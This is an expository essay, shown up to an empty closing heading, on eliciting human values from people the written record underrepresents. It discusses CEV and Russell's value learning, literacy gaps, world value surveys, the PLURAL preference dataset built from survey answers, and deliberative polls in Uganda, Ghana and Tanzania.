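# Asking people directly: gathering evidence of values from populations the written record underrepresents

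## What the written record leaves out

Much of what we know about human values comes from writing. Laws, scriptures, novels, letters, court judgments and internet forum posts show some of what their writers thought fair, shameful or worth a sacrifice. The *written record*, meaning all writing that survives and can be read, is enormous, but it is lopsided because many people never wrote anything or wrote things that nobody kept.

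The written record is now also used to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and in doing so they pick up a good deal about how people judge one another's conduct. *Corpus evidence* is whatever a program or a human reader can infer about human values from the written record. It is scarce for an *underrepresented population*, a group whose share of the written record is much smaller than its share of humanity. One remedy is *elicitation*, which means obtaining evidence of people's values by asking them, or by having them choose between options, instead of reading what they happened to write.

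### The idea of learning values from text

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay for the research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gave an early and influential account of why an AI would need to know what people value. He proposed that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured further together. It should then act on those wishes so far as they agree. These shared wishes are humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV.

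In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A honours his request but leaves him without a diamond. CEV applies the same idea to moral and political questions, where the missing knowledge is much harder to supply. Yudkowsky also allowed that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement under CEV is not a majority vote. Leaving out a small group with firm views could therefore change the result a great deal.

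Yudkowsky called parts of the essay obsolete when he released it, but the core idea lasted. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the aim as doing what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew and could consider all the arguments, to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

CEV defines a target, not a method for inferring values from texts. When a correspondent asked whether the method would treat current and historical humans as a data set and extend the trends, Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. Nobody knows how to build such models for eight billion people, so the written record serves as a substitute that already exists.

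The case for using the written record comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell wants machines whose only purpose is to realise human values. They would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by observing human choices. He builds on a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine works out how to behave so as to score well. In the inverse version, the machine observes behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning can infer something about how much the owner values coffee.

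Machines can learn about human values without observing people in their homes. Russell points to the "vast amounts of written and filmed information about humans doing things", which also records how other people react. Those reactions are important because a story in which a man steals a goat and his neighbours stop speaking to him is evidence of how people regard theft, even if the author never states a rule against it. Russell expects that we will be able to build models of human values from this material long before we have superintelligent AI.

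*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a machine that begins with a prior, a probability distribution over what a human might want, and updates it as evidence comes in. Russell acknowledges that actions do not always reflect values, since the loser of a chess game did not want to lose. It also follows from his account that a machine with no evidence about a person can rely only on its prior, and a prior built from text is based on the people who wrote.

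It would hardly matter whose words a machine had read if people everywhere wanted much the same things, but Russell gives a reason to doubt that they do. He thinks people probably form their preferences partly by absorbing those that explain the behaviour of the people around them. He adds that this would tend to make cultures somewhat independent of the brain's dopamine-based reward system, which otherwise makes them more alike. If he is right, researchers would need to study the values of a community with no writing, because those of its literate neighbours are an uncertain guide.

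Russell counts artefacts and social structures as evidence of preferences, along with commands, requests and even inaction. People who never write still leave such evidence when they build houses, divide land and arrange marriages. But a machine trained on text and film can use this evidence only where somebody has described or filmed it.

### Who is missing, and why

People drop out of the written record in several ways, and the remedies differ.

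For most of history, most people never wrote, and many still don't. According to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a notice from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy skills in 2024, and two-thirds of them were women. Adult literacy stood at 88%, and six in ten illiterate adults lived in sub-Saharan Africa or in Central and Southern Asia. The UN Development Programme's *The words that change lives*, published in September 2026, still used the figure of 739 million.

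That number is best read as a minimum. Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, written for the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, gives the statistical definition of literacy as the ability to read and write, with understanding, a short and simple sentence about one's everyday life. Some countries test this, and others ask people whether they can do it. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* points out that these figures do not show whether someone can use reading and writing in daily life, for instance to fill out a job application. They reveal even less about whether the person has ever written down an opinion. A farmer who signs her name and reads a price list counts as literate, but she may leave no more text behind than a neighbour who cannot read.

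Other people did write, but their writing was lost or never digitized. Letters rot, parish registers burn, and a family's account books sit in a cupboard. For living people, internet access gives a rough idea of how many are left out. *Measuring digital development* (ITU, 2025), a report by the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 6 billion people were using the internet in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not, most of them in low- and middle-income countries.

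The offline and illiterate populations overlap only partly. Even if all 739 million illiterate people had no internet access, they would make up about a third of the 2.2 billion people offline. The rest would be young children or people who can read and write at a basic level, and whose words have little chance of entering a collection of text gathered from the web. Even people who are online may add little to it. Someone who uses a phone for voice messages and video counts as an internet user but contributes almost no text that a language model could learn from.

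These gaps in the record are worse because many languages are rarely or never written. *Ethnologue*, a standard catalogue of the world's languages, lists a little over 7,000 living languages and has estimated that roughly 3,000 are probably unwritten. The count is uncertain because a language may have an alphabet, devised by a missionary or linguist, that hardly anyone uses. Many speakers of these languages write in one they learned at school, such as French, Hindi or Spanish, but what they write in it for officials and strangers may poorly represent what they tell their children at home.

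Some people appear in the written record only because somebody else described them. Enslaved people appear in their owners' ledgers, and colonised villagers in the reports of district officers. No agency publishes a figure for this group, and it is hard to see how one could, because text about them exists and may be plentiful. That text is primarily evidence about the people who wrote it. Readers who find forty volumes by a community's administrators may not notice that the community's own words are missing, as they would if they found nothing at all. A language model trained on those volumes can produce a fluent account of what the community values without a single sentence from any of its members.

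Yudkowsky ran into a version of this problem while defending CEV. He wrote that if only 20% of people cared about being kind, they might still account for all the famous acts of kindness that everyone likes to remember and pass on. The written record would then look much as it does now, and conclusions drawn from it about humanity at large would be badly wrong. He doubted that things were so bleak, but he called his evidence for this intuitive and worthless, and observed of people below the average that "their interviews don't often show up in the history books".

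Scanning archives can recover neglected writing, including writing by people who have died, but it can't recover writing from people who never wrote. If they are still alive, the direct way to learn their values is to ask them. The same applies to people known only through others' descriptions.

### Asking people

Russell's theory gives a reason to ask people directly even where plenty of text exists. A robot that only watches its owner make coffee learns slowly and may miss what matters, such as what to do when the pot has been left on the heat too long. Russell argues that the owner should explain things and the robot should ask questions. In his later essay, he treats stating a preference as one more kind of human action a machine can learn from.

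Deciding whom to ask is harder. The *coverage* of a study is the part of its target population that has a real chance of being included. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. Suppose a country has 8 million adults in towns and 2 million in remote villages, and researchers draw 1,000 people at random from each group. A villager has a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection and a townsperson 1 in 8,000, so each townsperson's answer must count four times as much. If 30% of the townspeople and 70% of the villagers agree with a statement, the raw average is 50%, but the correct national figure is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%, or 38%.

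An *opt-in panel*, by contrast, is a pool of people who have signed up to take paid online studies. The company Prolific runs a well-known one. Researchers can fill a study within days and balance it by age, sex or education. But they cannot say what chance any given member of the public had of taking part, and people without internet access had none. If the villagers in the imaginary country are all offline, a panel of typical townspeople will yield 30%, whether it has a thousand members or a hundred thousand.

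Probability samples also miss people. Interviewers skip districts where there is fighting, the household list may be ten years old, and some of the people selected refuse to talk. Still, researchers who started with a known chance of selecting each person can usually say roughly whom they missed.

Some elicited answers end up in a research report and go no further. Others shape an AI model directly, and three terms from that work recur often enough to need defining:

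- A *preference dataset* is a collection of people's choices or ratings among alternative AI responses to the same prompt. A participant might see four answers to a question about caring for elderly parents and pick the best.
- A *constitution*, in this setting, is a written list of principles that developers use to train or steer an AI model. Members of the public can propose the principles or vote on them.
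- *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. When the new material consists of elicited answers, fine-tuning is a way to shift the model's behaviour towards what the participants said.

### Two limits on what asking can do

Researchers can elicit values only from living people. This matters little for CEV as Yudkowsky framed it, which takes into account the wishes of "those billions now in existence". But it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how human values vary across history, or what people have learned from living under institutions that no longer exist. When the last elderly speakers of a language die, researchers can no longer learn their views unless somebody has recorded them.

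Elicitation also records only what people say now, which may differ from what they would want after reflection. The CEV essay calls a person's actual decision "ground zero" and measures extrapolation by its distance from there. A person would readily accept a short-distance conclusion once somebody explained it, but would need extended education and argument to accept a medium-distance one. An ordinary interview stays at ground zero. Organisers who give participants information and time to argue may get a short way beyond it, but nobody has a procedure for collecting the answers people would give after fifty more years of thought. There may also be no single later self whose answers should count. Russell notes that preferences change with experience, and asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

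This is a weaker objection to elicitation than it might appear, because most of the written record also consists of what people said at some moment, often in anger or for money. A living respondent can also tell the people asking that they have misunderstood her. Yudkowsky was interested in extrapolating what people would want, but he thought a human helper should not go past the point where a friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligent machine, but the people now running surveys and training chatbots are human helpers, so his advice for human helpers applies to them.

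### Four questions for any such project

Researchers have elicited people's values in many ways, from face-to-face surveys and village deliberations to online votes and recorded speech. What each method adds depends largely on whether it reaches people outside the written record or mostly those already in it. Cost matters too. Sending an interviewer who speaks the right language to a remote household is expensive, so a project with a fixed budget has to choose between reaching more people and reaching those who are harder to find.

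The organisers of a study also influence its findings, because they choose the topics, the wording, the languages and often the possible answers. When the answers are fixed, participants cannot pick one that isn't listed. A study can therefore reach the right people and still end up recording only how they rank the organisers' own concerns.

A small, properly drawn sample can provide more information about a population than a huge, skewed corpus. When researchers combine interviews with text, they therefore can't judge by size how much weight each deserves. Simply adding a few thousand interviews to trillions of words of text would leave the interviews with almost no influence.

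## Face-to-face value surveys, and turning their answers into training data

For more than forty years, two research programmes have asked samples of people around the world what they value. The World Values Survey grew out of the European Values Study in 1981. The European Values Study now organises most of the interviews in Europe, and the World Values Survey most of those elsewhere. Both ask a common core of questions about family, work, religion, politics and morals, such as which qualities children should learn and whether bribery is ever justifiable. The latest combined file holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page by GESIS, the German archive that looks after the European data.

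In July 2026, four researchers at Cornell University released PLURAL, which turns some of these answers into preference data for training language models. It can only represent people the surveys reached.

### How the interviews work

Each national team draws a probability sample of adults living in private households, whatever their nationality or language. Many teams first choose districts, then households within them, then one adult in each household. The World Values Survey sets a minimum "effective" sample of 1,200 people in countries with more than 2 million inhabitants, 1,000 in smaller ones and 1,500 in very large and varied ones such as China and Brazil. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a team that interviews several people in each village learns less than one that spreads the same number of interviews across the country, and it has to do more interviews to reach the same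 effective sample.

In most countries an interviewer then visits the selected person, reads out the questions from a printed form or a screen, and records the answers, so people who never learned to read can take part. Under the instructions in the World Values Survey questionnaire, interviewers don't read out "don't know" as an option and record it only if the respondent volunteers it. This discourages people from using it to avoid thinking about a question, but someone who has never considered the question before may pick one of the listed answers to be helpful.

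Teams in a few rich countries used written questionnaires instead of interviewing people face to face. The Japanese, Australian and New Zealand teams sent theirs by post, and the Canadian team ran its survey online. Respondents had to be able to read, but this excluded far fewer people than it would in a country with low literacy.

### Whom they still miss

National teams must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. In a country of 1.4 billion people, a language with 200 million speakers falls below that threshold. GESIS lists Hindi as the only language used in the 2023 Indian interviews, so a Tamil speaker who knew no Hindi could hardly have taken part. Interviewers used only Urdu in Pakistan, only Arabic in Iraq, and only Spanish in Bolivia, Guatemala and Peru, where many people speak an indigenous language at home. Teams can cover more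 languages, as the Philippine team did by interviewing in seven.

Many people who speak a minority language can also answer in the national one. Those who can't are likely to be older and rural, with little schooling, so they are also unlikely to have written anything. Leaving them out does not reduce the sample size, because the team interviews other people to reach its target of 1,200.

War has kept Afghanistan, Syria, Yemen, Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo out of the combined file. Ethiopia and Myanmar are in it, but interviewers visited both in early 2020, before the war in Tigray and the Myanmar coup. Apart from Ethiopia, the only sub-Saharan countries in the file are Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. In every country, the surveys cover only private households, which excludes prisoners, soldiers in barracks and long-term hospital patients.

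Afrobarometer, a network of African research organisations, fills much of the African gap. Its interviewers also work face to face with probability samples, usually of 1,200 or 2,400 people per country, and alternate between men and women from one household to the next. Instead of the World Values Survey's 15% rule, Afrobarometer aims to interview every respondent in a language they speak fluently. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that Afrobarometer interviewed 54,436 people in 118 languages in its ninth round.

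To keep costs down, Afrobarometer's interviewers do eight interviews in each place they visit, so a sample of 1,200 comes from 150 places. Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for a sample of that size. This assumes 1,200 people chosen independently, and clustering widens the margin. If the answers of people in the same place have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.7. The 1,200 interviews then carry about as much information as 706 independent ones, and the margin is about 3.7 points. That is still precise enough to distinguish a country where 40% hold a view from one where 60% do.

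Afrobarometer has gaps too. It samples only citizens, which leaves out refugees and migrants whom the World Values Survey would in principle include. Its teams sometimes have to skip areas made unsafe by conflict, although they record each exclusion in a technical report published with the data. Much of the questionnaire is about government, the economy and public services, so it provides less evidence on family life or religion.

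### The current wave

The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024, starting with Canada and Thailand, and hopes to cover more than 80 countries. A year later, the World Values Survey (2025) was still advertising for researchers to run surveys in many countries of Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. Researchers must also raise the money for fieldwork in their country. This has worked well in Britain. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, announces a £1 million research council grant for a survey in 2026. A country without such a funder may drop out of the wave, even if its people's views are almost absent from the written record.

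Fieldwork for the sixth wave of the European Values Study started in one country in December 2025 and in others during 2026 (European Values Study, *Survey 2026*). The two programmes agreed in 2023 to produce another combined file, covering 2024 to 2028. Until it appears, anyone who wants comparable answers from around the world has to rely on the previous wave. Afrobarometer, which works to a faster schedule, finished a round in 38 countries in 2025. It reported in July 2026 that the next round had begun in Zimbabwe and Gabon, with up to 40 countries to follow by the end of 2027 (Afrobarometer, 2026).

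### From survey answers to preference triplets

A survey answer is usually a choice among a few options, which standard methods of preference training cannot use directly. They need *preference triplets*, each consisting of a prompt, a response the person would prefer and one they would like less. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce such triplets from the combined survey file. It calls the file the Integrated Values Survey, though the European Values Study's *New dataset versions* uses that name for a longer series going back to 1981.

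They first put related questions back together, which produced 59 groups. The file stores each item separately, but interviewers ask about the importance of family, work and leisure together, and the answers make more sense side by side.

Next they removed groups that did not concern values, using a distinction from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. *Prescriptive* beliefs are about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as that children should be obedient. *Descriptive* beliefs are about how things are, such as whether elections are fair. *Primitive* beliefs are basic convictions about oneself and the universe, such as belief in God, though here the category also included personal habits like attending religious services. Two of the researchers independently labelled every group and agreed on 79.7% of them. They kept the 35 groups that at least one had labelled prescriptive,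 added six after discussion and dropped the other 18, which left 41.

Agarwal and colleagues reason, sensibly, that only prescriptive beliefs help an AI decide what to recommend when somebody faces a dilemma. But for a devout respondent, belief in God may be the reason for half of the answers that remain, and these questions give the language model that writes the triplets no information about that belief.

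Processing all 156,658 people would have been expensive, so the researchers took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, only one of which, Zimbabwe, is in Africa. They matched each sample to the national population by sex, age and education, and simulated the draw 10,000 times for each candidate sample size to check that 100 people were enough for a close match. But even a closely matched sample can provide little information about smaller groups, since a community that makes up 3% of a country will have about three members in it. Even for the country as a whole, a percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of almost 10 points.

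In the last step, a language model receives one respondent's demographic profile and their answers to one group of questions. It writes five scenarios in which such a person might ask an AI for advice, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, forming a triplet. A second prompt then expands the short responses into full chatbot-style answers. The researchers chose randomly among three models (GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2) so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. They report roughly 500,000 triplets in total, although 2,000 people, 41 question groups per person and five triplets per group would give 410,000.

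### What became of one woman's answer

One respondent is a Brazilian woman in her fifties who left school after the lower secondary level and lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. Agarwal and colleagues print her profile and a finished triplet, but not her answers. The triplet probably comes from a question on political action, in which interviewers ask whether a person has joined an unofficial strike, might join one or would never do so, and she presumably said she never would.

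In the scenario written for her, she works in a factory that has had two accidents in a month. Her coworkers want to strike for better safety, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred response advises her not to join. It warns that she could be fired, recommends complaining to human resources or a government safety agency, and tells her to put her job and her family's stability first. The other response argues that the danger in the factory is worse than the risk of striking and that management can't fire everyone.

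Her printed profile doesn't mention a factory, an accident or a fear of dismissal. If she did say that she would never join an unofficial strike, it could have been because she thinks strikes are wrong, dislikes the people who organise them, or remembers what happened to strikers under military rule. She might also have made an exception for a factory where people were getting hurt. The model added its own reason, and a chatbot trained on the triplet learns that reason along with her answer.

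A second printed example shows the same thing for someone even less likely to appear in the written record. The respondent is an Indian man over 60 who did not finish primary school. The scenario describes him as a rice farmer in a village, although his profile places him in a city of at least 100,000 people. The government wants farmers to switch to crops that need less water, and the preferred response urges him to switch in several paragraphs of polished English about legacy and "water security". An interviewer did reach this man and record his choices, but the arguments and the voice come from a language model.

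### Does the survey information survive?

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the triplets preserve the information in the survey answers. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time when given the respondent's survey answers and 78.0% of the time when given a numerical summary of their triplets, compared with 20% for random guessing. The conversion therefore loses some information but keeps most of what distinguishes these countries. The spread of views within each country also stayed about the same.

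They also read 50 triplets by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the questions and to the direction of the respondent's answers. Most of the mistakes they noticed were in the settings, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The check on direction is useful, but it can't show whether the reasons are right, because the survey did not collect respondents' reasons.

The main test was whether training a model on a country's triplets makes it behave more like people in that country. For each of the five countries, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1, a small open model, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Each copy then answered 900 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to divide a bonus equally or by merit. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 7 on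 nine cultural dimensions, including assertiveness, respect for hierarchy and planning for the future.

The researchers compared these scores with country profiles from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. They measured error as the average absolute gap between model and country across the nine dimensions. Fine-tuning on PLURAL reduced this error in all five countries, from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Simply telling the model where the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, too little to distinguish from chance. Community Alignment, another preference dataset, reduced it moderately for India and not at all for Brazil.

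These gains might have come from what the language models had already learned about each country and not from the respondents' answers. To test this, the researchers had the same models write triplets for India in the same two stages, but replaced the real answers with invented character descriptions that mention India, taken from a large collection called PersonaHub.

| Training data for the Indian model | Average error | Change |
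|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, about 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, about 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all Indian triplets | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, the real answers reduced the error more than twice as much as the invented characters did. This is the best evidence in the study that asking people adds something that models trained on the written record lack, but it comes from one country and one small model. On two Qwen models, tested only for Brazil, PLURAL reduced the error by just 6.7% and 6.0%.

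### How close the models get

The table also shows that the best Indian model is still 0.943 points away from India's GLOBE profile, while the profiles of the five countries differ from one another by an average of only 0.494 points. If India is typical of the five, another country's profile would be a better guide to Indian values than the model trained on Indian answers. Part of the model's distance from India may arise because GLOBE's scores come from questionnaires and the models' scores come from an AI judge, so the two scales may not match exactly.

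The five fine-tuned models also ended up much alike. They differ by only 0.089 points on average, so they preserve about 18% of the variation between the countries. This complicates the main result, because a shift shared by all five models could have reduced the error for every country even if each model learned little about its own country. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the profiles in two dimensions and concluded that each model moves in the right direction for its country, but not far enough. A stricter test would score the Indian model against Japan's profile and the Japanese model against India's.

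They blame the training method more than the data for the loss. With *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate the preferred responses without seeing the others, the models kept 23% of the variation between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. This supports their explanation, though the models still lost over two-thirds of the variation even after two passes.

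The researchers also had 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, recruited through the opt-in panel Prolific, compare pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which. These evaluators chose the response more typical of values in their country. Against the original model, the estimated chance of choosing the PLURAL version was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, it was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil, where the result was again not significant.

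All these comparisons used 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker in ordinary use. The evaluators were also unrepresentative of their countries. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30, and no Indian or Brazilian evaluator was over 60. The researchers tried to limit this problem by asking evaluators about their country's values rather than their own, but a young man in a city may know little about what elderly villagers think. Prolific had too few members in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run a human test in either country.

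### Objections and replies

Language models trained on the skewed written record wrote every scenario and response in PLURAL. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the hand check and the PersonaHub comparison show that the data is based on the survey rather than on stereotypes. Their argument holds for the direction of people's choices but not for the reasons behind them, and the strike example suggests that reasons make up much of a triplet.

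The triplets are also all in English, though few respondents were interviewed in it. Some of the researchers had found in earlier work that models built for particular regions could be fluent in the local language and still reflect American values, so the team kept the language constant to isolate the values. That makes sense for a scientific comparison, but a word for duty to one's parents may have no good English equivalent, and survey researchers already struggle to make one question mean the same thing in different cultures.

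GLOBE raises a different problem because its profiles come from about 17,300 middle managers, who are educated, employed and far more likely than most people to appear in the written record. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They chose GLOBE because it covers different people and concepts from the surveys behind PLURAL, so a model cannot do well on it merely by reproducing its training data. But a model that came to reflect the values of farmers who never went to school would be marked wrong wherever those values differed from those of managers in the capital.

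### When a country's values include unequal treatment

Fine-tuning brought the models closer to the country profiles on most of the nine dimensions, but hardly changed them on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the original model to treat men and women equally, and that the new data did little to change this. For some countries, a closer match would have meant answers that favour men for jobs. The researchers ask whether such answers would represent a culture faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias, but leave the question open.

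The researchers did not filter the data. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the procedure produced responses arguing for that position. The researchers say that they did not want to impose their own values on the dataset, and that others in the field should decide how to handle such views. There is a good case for keeping the answers, since a survey that deleted unwelcome ones would no longer be evidence of what people think, but training a model to argue for those views needs a separate justification.

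Developers also have to decide whose values represent a country. Suppose 60 of the 100 respondents favour men for jobs and 40 do not. With five triplets per person, the training data contains 300 triplets for the preference and 200 against it, so a model trained on all of them will tend to side with the majority, even when the user is a woman looking for work. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a national average is only one possible target, and PLURAL keeps each respondent's triplets separate so that others can choose a different one. A chatbot could also tell the woman that most people in her country favour men for jobs, without defending that view. PLURAL's triplets do little to train a model to do this, because the researchers instructed the models that wrote them to take sides.

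## Deliberative polls, in villages and online

Face-to-face surveys record people's choices but seldom their reasons, and some respondents have never thought about the subject. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed a method called the *Deliberative Poll* that deals with both problems. A random sample of people answer a survey, learn about the issue, discuss it in small groups and then answer the survey again. If the organisers record the discussions, they also have the arguments people made.

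Before 2014, nobody had run a Deliberative Poll in which most participants had little schooling. Some critics thought trying would be pointless. The political theorist Russell Hardin wrote that deliberation would work, if at all, only in parlours and at academic conferences. If he was right, the method could add little to the written record.

### How the method works

The first test of deliberative polling in Africa took place in July 2014, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® in the Bududa and Butaleja Districts of Uganda*. Both are farming districts of about 200,000 people in the Mount Elgon region, where floods and rock slides regularly force families out of their homes. A team from Makerere University in Kampala ran the polls with help from Stanford (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017, *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa*).

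After focus groups and interviews in both districts, an advisory group of academics, officials and charities drew up 36 policy options for people to discuss, covering resettlement, land and population growth.

The team then drew a random sample by choosing households at random and then one person in each, because census data were flawed and mobile coverage was unreliable. An interviewer visited that person at home and asked them to rate all 36 options from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 10 (extremely important). This first survey was conducted aloud, like the face-to-face value surveys, and took 35 to 40 minutes.

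Participants then gathered for two days. Organisers showed films presenting the arguments for and against each proposal, instead of sending out a booklet as they do in richer countries. Participants split into groups of about 14, each with a moderator trained to bring out minority opinions without giving their own. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with differing views, and everybody came together to hear the answers.

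At the end, participants answered the survey again, one by one and in confidence. The groups did not vote or try to agree, because people who have to reach a verdict, as jurors do, may give in to the majority. People who could not read still had to tell an interviewer their answers, so they had less privacy than a secret ballot would give.

Some Deliberative Polls add a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't attend the event. If support for a proposal rises by ten points among participants and by three in the control group, the event probably accounts for seven of the ten. The Ugandan researchers could only compare participants' answers with their own earlier ones.

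### What changed in two Ugandan districts

In each district, about two-thirds of participants had at most a primary education, including 10% in Bududa and 8% in Butaleja who had never been to school. Almost nine in ten were farmers. Fishkin and colleagues do not give a literacy rate, but few participants are likely to have left much writing behind. Nearly all of those invited came. The organisers paid for transport and gave each person about seven dollars a day, and local leaders backed the project.

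Women were harder to reach, and men made up 59% of participants in Bududa and 66% in Butaleja. Interviewers chose at random from a list of household members, but the first person they met supplied the list, and any woman that person left out could not be selected. Fishkin and colleagues reply that women's interests were well represented, since both districts put sending girls to school at or near the top of their priorities. But that ranking shows what a mostly male sample wanted for girls, and women might have ranked the other options differently.

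The largest shifts in Butaleja concerned practical matters. The share of participants who thought it important to send flood warnings by text message fell from 60% to 42%, while support for sirens rose from 79% to 92%. Fishkin and colleagues think people had considered how often the electricity and phone signal fail. Support for banning settlement in high-risk areas rose from 46% to 67%.

Support for making communities responsible for clearing silt from riverbeds rose from 52% to 64% in Bududa but fell from 55% to 42% in Butaleja, where the discussions had shown participants how much machinery the work would take. The two districts used the same questionnaire but moved in opposite directions on this question, so participants are unlikely to have just picked up an answer the organisers wanted.

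The recordings captured people's reasons, which the ratings alone could not. Officials had been merging small clinics and schools into larger ones, but after the discussions people in Bududa ranked small village clinics second among the 36 options and one-room schools third. They explained that young children could not walk as far as the larger schools, and that parents kept girls at home for fear that somebody would assault them on the way. Fishkin and colleagues report that officials were receptive, but do not report that they reopened any clinics.

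### Tamale: when almost every rating goes up

The next poll took place in January 2015 in Tamale, a fast-growing city in northern Ghana. In *Deliberation for Development*, Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues (2019) say the population has low literacy but, like the Ugandan team, give no rate. Interviewers surveyed 243 people from randomly chosen households, and 208 of them completed the two days of deliberation. Each day began with a 15-minute film. Graduate students who spoke the local language led the 15 discussion groups.

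Participants rated 40 proposals on water, sanitation and food. Support for training people to plant backyard gardens rose the most, from 7.14 to 8.34 on the ten-point scale. Support for growing fonio, a neglected local grain, rose from 8.05 to 9.02, and support for banning plastic carrier bags rose from 6.79 to 7.64. Chirawurah and colleagues found 28 statistically significant changes.

Of the 40 ratings, 39 went up, which makes these changes hard to interpret. People who have spent two days hearing about cholera and food shortages may rate everything a little higher, whether or not they have weighed one proposal against another. The poll had no control group. Chirawurah and colleagues admit that the arguments in favour were mostly stronger than those against, because their advisory committee had picked sensible proposals.

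A question that forced a choice provides better evidence. Many people in Tamale water their vegetables with untreated waste water, which produces more food but spreads disease. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 (grow as much as possible, even with waste water from toilets) to 10 (use only clean water, even if that means fewer vegetables). The average rose from 9.04 to 9.53.

The recordings show how people thought about this. One participant accepted that a ban on waste water would put some people out of work, but argued that the city would otherwise spend the same money treating the sick. Another wanted rainwater tanks in schools because children who go looking for a drink at break often don't come back. The survey answers behind PLURAL didn't include reasons like these, so a language model had to make them up.

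People also learned a little. After two days, the share of correct answers to five factual questions had risen from 25% to 37.5%. Two successive heads of the city assembly, from different parties, said they intended to act on the results.

### Tanzania: comparing a film with a discussion

Neither of these polls could separate the effect of discussion from the effect of information, but a larger project in Tanzania tried to. The country had discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual output, and politicians were arguing about what to do with the money. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) began with a national probability sample of 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods. Interviewers asked the questions in Kiswahili, and a later version of the study, *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur,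 Birdsall and colleagues, 2022), prints them in English.

The researchers invited 702 people, chosen at random, to watch a 30-minute film about the arguments over gas, shown near their homes. They then invited 401 of these viewers, again chosen at random, to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came. Everyone in the original sample received a free mobile phone so interviewers could call back some weeks later, and the interviewers reached 93%.

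The table compares the control group with people invited only to the film and with people invited to both the film and the event. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.29 moves a person from the middle to below about 61% of the population.

| Opinion or knowledge | Film only | Film and event |
|---|---|---|
| Export gas instead of using it for cheap energy at home | −0.02 | +0.27 |
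| Save the revenue instead of spending it now | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Pay the revenue to households in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Spend on health and education before infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Publish contracts and allow independent oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

The film taught people some facts but did not measurably change their opinions on policy, while the event changed several. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself made the difference. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because people in Dar es Salaam also spent two days questioning experts, so they had more information as well as more discussion. Separating the two effects would require a third group that heard the experts without talking to one another.

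Before the event, poorer people favoured cash payments much more than richer people did. Support fell most among poorer participants, which brought their views closer to those of richer participants and of the officials, academics and staff of charities and development banks whom the researchers surveyed separately. The poorer participants may have learned something about how such schemes work, or they may have deferred to people with more education and status.

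### Who speaks, and who gives way

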